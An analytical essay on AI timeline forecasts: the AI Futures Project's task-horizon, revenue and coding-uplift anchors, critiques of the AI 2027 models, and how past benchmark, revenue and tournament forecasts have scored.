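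All three methods, which the project calls anchors, start from the same simulation of effective compute, which uses forecasts of computing power, research staff and the automation of research. The simulation converts effective compute into the ECI, which the August version sets at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Each anchor then estimates the level at which the automated coder arrives.

The task-horizon anchor extends METR's trend to the length of task an automated coder would need to handle. The revenue anchor extends the trend in the leading AI developer's yearly revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. This anchor assumes that revenue growth will slow and that revenue currently rises five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

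The third anchor is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the extrapolated quantity is uplift minus one.

They give uplift the most weight because the uplift an automated coder would provide is clearer than the task horizon or revenue it would correspond to. They also favor it because they expect uplift minus one to stay closer to exponential growth as effective compute rises, whereas forecasters disagree strongly about whether the task horizon will accelerate. They concede that the task horizon is easier to measure.

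The choice of threshold has been a serious weakness of the task-horizon method. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his required task horizon at 80% success from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change makes his forecast about six months earlier. A year before, Lifland's 80% range for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years. That range spans almost 14 doublings, which would take more than four and a half years at the same pace. By comparison, raising the required coding uplift from 10 to 100 adds fewer than four doublings.

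In April 2026 the project called the task horizon the best single piece of evidence, and its model used no other anchor. By August uplift had the largest weight. No backtest prompted the change, and the forecasts moved only slightly.

### Why uplift minus one might grow exponentially

A simpler model shows where the exponential could come from. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It assumes that AI does its share *f* of the tasks so quickly that human work on the rest is the only limit. People can then concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − *f*, so

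uplift = 1/(1 − f)

Subtracting one gives

uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f)

The note also assumes that *f* follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. This implies

f/(1 − f) = (E/E_half)^v

where E is effective compute, E_half is the amount needed to automate half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation follows. If E grows exponentially, uplift minus one does too.

Kwa estimates that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. He also puts algorithmic improvement at fivefold a year and compute growth at 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. These figures imply that uplift minus one initially doubles every 5 to 14 months. His model covers all AI research and development, and coding will probably be automated sooner, so the range for coding may be lower.

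There is also a problem with the threshold under this formula. An uplift of 20 corresponds to automating 95% of the tasks, so if people still have to do the other 5%, a company that dismissed all its engineers would get no finished work. A reader of the August update similarly asked why a speed-up should show that AI could work without human coders. The full AI Futures model avoids this problem by letting the automation curve pass 100%, while Kwa's curve only approaches 100%. Forecasters still have to guess the uplift at which engineers become dispensable, though this may be easier than guessing the required task horizon.

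### Working through Kokotajlo's numbers

The simplified version of the uplift forecast needs only three inputs:

months = D × log₂[(U_needed − 1)/(U_now − 1)]

D is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, D at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that is May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

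| Inputs | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 4.2 | 21 |
| Current uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Current uplift 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Current uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 |
| Uplift needed 10 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Uplift needed 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Uplift needed 100 | 6.6 | 33 |

Varying the required uplift over a plausible range changes the forecast date least, which supports the project's preference for this anchor. But the method replaces an uncertain end point with an uncertain starting point, because estimates of current uplift run from 1.04 to 4, whereas METR can at least measure the present task horizon. Changing current uplift and doubling time together has a much larger effect. An uplift of 4 with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives a date in mid-2027, while an uplift of 1.2 with a doubling time of 10 months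 gives early 2032.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The value of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in spring 2026. Kokotajlo also considered AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

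The evidence for the doubling time is thinner. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

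Two surveys are very weak evidence of a trend. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Subtracting one from the uplift also magnifies small errors in the early value. If the true uplift in September 2025 had been 1.5, the corrected doubling time would be nearly five months, and the forecast would move from 15 months to 21.

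The project argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased. This is true if people always overstate uplift minus one by the same proportion, but they may not. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Their true uplift was below 1, so uplift minus one was negative and had no doubling time.

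Eight months before the update, Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that he thought coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if there had been a high-quality study every six months for several years. The surveys fall far short of that, so the predictor with the most weight has the shortest history. METR's note also says that a backtest of its own model is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

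### What code output adds

Forecasters can count finished code instead of asking staff how much faster they work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate *researcher uplift*, the increase in a researcher's total output, which includes planning, writing and running experiments as well as coding.

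He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest model, producing eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. He then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. When the elasticity is low, researchers spend most of their time on the other work.

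| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Researcher uplift hardly changes with the assumed usefulness of extra code. If extra code is of little use, people must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much of it in so little time, and they spend the hours they save on other work. But the project's anchor depends on the coding speed-up, which varies almost fivefold. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a speed-up of 4.8 would put the automated coder about 12 months away, while a speed-up of 23 would mean it had already arrived.

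The largest figure is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 20, because Anthropic still employs engineers. The extra lines of code may be worth less than the old ones, or the two kinds of speed-up may not be comparable. In METR's trial, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa also suspects that people now write a lot of barely useful code, sometimes because it is fun. His central estimate for researcher uplift is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He notes that measuring how much time Anthropic's researchers now spend coding would narrow the range.

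Neither figure measures the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on compute. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt that raises researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Using any of these figures in place of coding uplift would change the forecast considerably.

### Does agreement between the anchors count?

Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. The agreement should count for more if the anchors could have been wrong in different ways.

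The three anchors use the same conversion from capability to dates. Suppose they give invented thresholds of 185, 188 and 191 on the ECI for the automated coder, compared with the current score of 161.

| Threshold | Wait if the ECI rises 15 points a year | Wait if it rises 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 19 months | 29 months |
| 188 | 22 months | 32 months |
| 191 | 24 months | 36 months |

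The three anchors give similar dates in both columns, although slower growth delays every date by almost a year or more. Their agreement is some evidence about the threshold but almost none about the growth rate, because a shortage of power or money that slowed compute would affect all three. According to Halstead, the model's forecasts of compute and labour were also rough and had not been updated since December 2025.

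The same person also chose the inputs for all three anchors. Someone who expects automation in about two years may unintentionally choose a doubling time, a required task horizon and a revenue threshold that fit that expectation. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that subconscious bias is possible and says the authors tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simplified uplift forecast before he set his uplift inputs.

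All three anchors also depend partly on data from or about Anthropic. The uplift surveys come from Anthropic, the revenue trend is judged by Anthropic's revenue growth, and Anthropic's models have several of the highest task horizons. If Anthropic has had an unusually good year, all three anchors may overstate the pace of AI progress.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each of three forecasts has a typical error of *s*, and any two errors have correlation *r*, the typical error of their average is

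s × √[(1 + 2r)/3]

If the errors are independent, averaging cuts the error by 42%, from *s* to 0.58*s*. If their correlation is 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 7%, to 0.93*s*. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but the shared simulation and inputs suggest it is high.

Highly correlated forecasts agree more often whether they are right or wrong, so a mixture of them can have too narrow a range. A dilution prior would reduce this problem when the forecaster adds other models. Suppose the list consists of the AI Futures simulation's three anchors, a compute-slowdown model and a base rate. Equal weights would give the simulation 60% of the total, while treating its anchors as one approach would give it a third.

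The agreement justifies some extra confidence, but less than agreement among three separate forecasts would. Revenue and task horizons are different measurements, and a revenue anchor pointing to 2040 would have been a good reason to doubt the others. Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier because of how the predictions in *AI 2027* had turned out, a comparison that does not use the simulation.

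His co-authors adjusted the model's results in the opposite direction. Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his forecast to a later date to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. With so little history, these adjustments seem easier to defend than narrowing the range.

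### The two models behind *AI 2027*

The project's earlier forecasts show how much a model's structure can matter. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built two models for *AI 2027* to forecast when the *superhuman coder* would arrive, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

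One model extended METR's task horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes and doubling every four and a half months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to slowing growth. The accelerating curve has an odd property. Its doubling times add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

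so it reaches every possible task horizon, however long, in under four years. The table shows the wait from March 2025 for three requirements, before any adjustment for cost or for AI speeding up research.

| Required task horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |

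The first two requirements were Jurkovic's and Lifland's central estimates, and the third was the top of Lifland's range. On the accelerating curve, raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years added only four months, so the choice of curve mattered far more than the requirement. In the project's later model, according to METR's note, changing the equivalent parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

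The other model started from the predicted date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then added the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, including large codebases, missing feedback and high cost. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months, and those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch to about 75. Past trends supported only some of the estimates, and the rest were largely judgement.

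In April 2025, Lifland's medians were 2027 from the first model and 2028 from the second, and his overall forecast was 2030. In May he revised the two models' medians to 2029 and 2030.

The most detailed published criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025), which objects to the structure of the models as well as their inputs. It objects that the accelerating curve had little evidence behind it and that the original version allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure. To show the consequences, titotal cites a test in which the most likely date was still 2026 after someone changed the starting task horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds.

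Another of titotal's tests shows why a short history is a problem. Two different accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite task horizon and the other gave a horizon of only a few months. Titotal also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves and never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores.

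Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 reward. They replied that the fitted curve had influenced the choice of dates, and that nobody had enough data to validate every important part of such a model. They added that leaving out a factor such as AI-assisted research would be a strong assumption. They thought their model was the least bad one available, and still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

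They were right that a forecaster can't avoid judgement here, since a simple exponential also contains a judgement about the future. But this doesn't answer titotal's point that a detailed simulation can make guesses look like measurements. Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

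They also admitted a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. In their example, the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error made the median forecast about nine months too early.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaced both models in December 2025. With Lifland's central inputs and an accelerating task horizon, the old model had forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027. The new model forecast it for December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

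| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI-assisted research | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the task horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Limits on compute for experiments | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from better modelling, including correcting the programming error and an assumption that research never gets harder. New evidence about AI accounted for only a small part. Over the next three months, faster progress on METR's tasks and other evidence moved Lifland's median for the automated coder earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

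The December 2031 date was still inside the 80% range of Lifland's original task-horizon model, 2025 to 2039. Such a wide range was justified, because changing the model's structure moved the date by five years. The August mixture varies the anchors within one simulation, so it can't capture errors in the model's structure unless the forecasters widen the range themselves.

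## How the forecasts have performed

Forecasters set most of the weights in long-range AI forecasts by judgement, so the best check on that judgement is how earlier forecasts turned out. Many forecasts made a year ahead have now reached their target dates, as have a smaller number made two or three years ahead. Hardly any made five or more years ahead have a clear outcome yet.

### Benchmark scores after one year

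Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, counted 421 respondents. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and most had a little experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected faster progress than most experts did.

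In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast three of the same benchmarks with their method of predicting Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo. The table compares the two sets of forecasts with the outcomes. Cybench consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer. On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and human experts score 1.

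| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Pimpale model, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024, before about two thirds of the respondents answered.

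On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the forecasts from the statistical model and the survey were similar and wrong in the same direction. Averaging them would have left errors of about 7 and 18 points, hardly better than either forecast alone.

The survey did far better than the model on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unfair to the model. The model's forecasts for the first two benchmarks assume the best public scaffolds. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's results, and METR had made little effort to get the best performance from each AI system. When they assumed their own simple scaffold instead of the best public ones, they forecast only 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. The target dates, by contrast, differ by at most a few weeks.

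The central forecast for when an AI would match the human experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro did so by the end of 2025, which is within the interval, but a range of nearly eight years isn't much help in planning for the next year.

The survey's SWE-bench Verified forecast is less impressive when compared with a forecast of no change. The median respondent missed by 7 points, while repeating o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9. On Cybench, the median respondent missed by 20 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 47. In log odds, which account for the S-curve flattening near the top, the SWE-bench miss was about as large as the OSWorld miss and half as large as the Cybench miss.

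Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave. On Cybench, some had assumed the tasks were hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected reasoning models to do well and companies to train specifically for the test. These arguments were sensible, but the median forecast of 88% was higher than the 87% of problems that at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested could solve.

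The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out. The median was about 30% below the outcome among respondents who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI measured the outcome, and its best score for o3 was only 18.7%.

Two of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run some of the strongest models of late 2025 on it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. A difference of a few points on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of who forecast well.

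A more recent panel did worse. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

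The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the apparent five-year error rests on a test of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader points out that the four best earlier models had each solved one, and together had solved three different problems. Two or three extra problems on such a small test don't amount to five years of progress in software skill.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

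AI Digest also asked about effects outside the laboratory, and respondents were much less accurate. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4% in 2024.

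Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on an August estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

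Many respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Revenue | 58% |

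The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, very close to what it should be. Revenue surprised far more people than the benchmarks did. But each row has only one outcome, so a single unusual year could explain its result. Also, only about a third of respondents gave a valid range.

Another set of questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological and nuclear risk. All three happened. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI stopped tracking that category.

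Benchmarks were easier to forecast than effects in this survey, but it had only seven numerical questions and three scored probabilities. Benchmark scores have advantages that other targets lack, since they usually have a known maximum, their recent trends are public, and companies work directly to raise them. Public concern depends on what else Americans are worried about, and OpenAI's risk levels depend partly on its own decisions. Epoch AI suggests collecting better data on real-world effects, which would at least give forecasters a trend to extend.

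People who expected a dramatic event within the year generally did badly. *2025 in AI predictions*, one commentator's collection of public forecasts with a verdict on each, marks as false a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and a programmer's claim that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. It marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The collection isn't a random sample, but it shows that people erred in both directions, even in a year when revenue grew almost twice as much as expected.

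### The task horizon since 2025

METR's trend is easier to check because the forecast was a simple formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a task horizon of about one hour. The table projects that horizon forward 346 days, to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, using the doubling times that Kwa and colleagues published.

| Doubling time used | Forecast for February 2026 |
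|---|---|
| 240 days (slow end of the 95% interval) | 2.7 hours |
| 207 days (2019–2025 trend) | 3.2 hours |
| 166 days (fast end of the interval) | 4.2 hours |
| About 3 months (2024 models only) | About 14 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours, almost four times what the main trend implied. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5 hours, is above the whole range of forecasts from the longer record.

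METR also changed its test suite in the meantime. If each doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the new one, as Costa estimated, the 207-day forecast rises from 3.2 to about 4 hours, which is still far below 12. The 207-day trend was also too low on the old suite. It implied a task horizon of about two and a half hours for November 2025, but METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released that month.

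The last year's data therefore gave a much better forecast than the full six years, as we would expect from the error formula if the slope did change in 2024. But this is only one test, and a slope fitted to so few models could easily have been wrong in the other direction.

Forecasters who knew all this still tended to choose a rate that was too slow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest task horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, which implied a doubling time of between five and six months. A month later, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Her task-horizon forecast can't be scored exactly, because METR's January suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Her forecast for the ECI may turn out better. She expected 169 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's September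 trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027.

Cotra also made ten qualitative forecasts, which she scored five months early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She at first thought this forecast had clearly failed, but the case turned out to be more ambiguous, which shows that a qualitative forecast can be hard to score even for the person who made it.

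Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the task horizon at 80% success. The best model then had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

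Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling time of about 216 days, so the median expert was expecting roughly the old seven-month rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 had already shown progress well above it. The experts' median date for a task horizon of eight hours at 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's level. At the old rate that takes a little over nine months, so the experts' date would require progress to slow a great deal.

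In February 2026, Ge and colleagues forecast such a slowdown, using a sigmoid whose growth was fastest in June 2025. After that date, each half-year should add fewer hours to the task horizon than the one before. The record since then doesn't fit this forecast. The best task horizon grew by two hours between February and August 2025, from about one hour to about three, and then by about nine more by February 2026. The last figure is uncertain enough that growth could have slowed, but Mythos Preview makes that less likely. METR's task horizons at 50% success have been four to six times as long as those at 80%. Applying that ratio to Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would put its 50% horizon between 12 and 19 hours.

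These models are good evidence against the simple sigmoid. They hardly test the paper's other model, which multiplies several sigmoids together, because its forecast stays close to METR's line until about July 2026. Forecasters need reliable measurements from the second half of 2026 to test it.

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and stopped taking forecasts on 25 January. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the survey's questions on benchmarks, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion. Some can't be scored until the year ends, including one on the doubling time of the task horizon as of 31 December 2026. On a matching question at the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders at one point put the chance of a doubling time under four and a half months at 70%.

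### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* made many specific predictions for 2025 to 2027, and its authors have graded it twice. The first assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that progress through 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, with wide variation across individual predictions.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
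| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the scenario. That error is larger than the one in AI Digest's survey, despite the shorter period. The scenario's revenue forecast was more accurate than the survey's, although it covered only the leading company.

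The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives compute a lot of weight because seven of the 15 predictions concerned it, and most of those were on pace. The authors prefer the first method because they think compute is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than direct measures of capability.

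For the task horizon, the score depends on which forecast is used. At 80% success, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the published graph, which contained an error. Even the better score is weak evidence for the rest of the scenario, because the path steepens over time, and that acceleration hasn't happened. The path reaches a task horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. To get there from Mythos Preview's 3 hours in April, the task horizon would have to double about every seven weeks.

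The lowest score, 17%, was for the speed-up that AI gives to research, and this was largely a problem of measurement. Someone who appears to be one of the graders wrote, in a reply to an article on the blog Second Thoughts, that the score is mostly a result of a changed view of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. As an invented example, suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and forecasters later decide that it really rose from 1.0 to 1.25. The real gain was 0.25, or 83% of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, the gain was only 0.05, or 17%. A predictor with an uncertain present value is therefore hard to score as well as hard to extrapolate.

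In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the graders had dropped the older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where the scenario had been far too fast. The largest miss was now public concern about AI, as in AI Digest's survey. The written predictions had a mixed record too. The authors thought the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate, but the Chinese government had apparently not merged its country's AI projects by mid-2026 as the scenario described. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was probably no more than two months.

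The authors graded their own work, and many of the grades required judgement. But they reported several clear failures and published the individual predictions, so others can check the grading.

*AI 2027* described one fast path rather than a median forecast, so a pace below 100% also doesn't mean that AI progressed more slowly than its authors expected. They calculated that 65% of the scenario's pace would bring full automation of coding in late 2027 if nothing else changed. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a similar milestone was 2030, so the first year looks fast by comparison.

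### Tournaments over one to three years

The forecasting site Metaculus has the longest public record of short- and medium-range AI forecasts. It combines its users' forecasts in two ways. One is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The other gives more weight to users who have forecast well before, and makes the result more extreme to correct for the crowd's excessive caution.

Most of the questions in Metaculus' AI progress tournament came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* covers 16 numerical questions with a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI. Eight outcomes were on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slower or safer side, so the forecasters had no obvious bias towards optimism or pessimism. But they were badly overconfident. Only two outcomes fell inside the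 middle 50% of the forecast range, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do this badly about once in 500 tries.

Both successes concerned the number of papers researchers would publish on a topic. Counts of papers are fairly easy to extrapolate, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* expresses doubt that such questions are very informative about AI progress. Over about six months, the number of new preprints may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The tournament also asked about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, many of which run physical simulations and do little AI work.

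According to the same analysis, the forecasters in the tournament narrowly beat chance on numerical questions and did worse than forecasters on the site usually do. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who worked at Metaculus, analysed all the site's AI questions and found that the forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. They also objected that a claim of near-chance accuracy on yes-or-no questions relied on a small part of the record. Both analyses could be right, because they cover different questions. But a naive baseline is a low standard, and beating it doesn't show that the forecast ranges were wide enough.

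The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covers a slightly longer period. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

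| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but both groups overestimated progress in two climate technologies. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group expected. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse.

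Across all the resolved questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median did slightly better than assuming no change, and none that it beat extending the trend. These results support using simple averages for short and medium forecasts, with an extrapolated trend as one of the candidate forecasts.

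The tournament also asked how much the computing for the largest AI training run would cost. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in 2023 cost about $60 million. If so, spending had already passed the superforecasters' median a full year before the forecast date.

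The implied growth rates were probably further off. The superforecasters' ranges for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' ranges imply 6% to 20%. At 11% a year, $35 million in 2024 becomes $43 million in 2026. OpenAI projected that it would spend $32 billion on all its training in 2026. If its largest run took only 1% of that, it would cost $320 million, more than seven times as much.

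Some participants noticed that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed near $10 million for a few years. They extended that trend, as one would for a three-month forecast, but it was about to change. Others expected a shortage of text to keep models small, or thought that companies would soon "come to their senses" and spend less.

Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into an Epoch AI model that calculates a date for transformative AI. The model's median date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, and to 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth caused more of this difference than any other input. An error in the spending growth rate can therefore move a long forecast by decades.

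### Does short-range skill carry over?

Horizon-specific weighting is necessary only if accuracy at one horizon is a poor guide to accuracy at another. The tournament provides some indirect evidence that it is a poor guide. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, so weighting participants by short-range accuracy would hardly change the long-range forecast.

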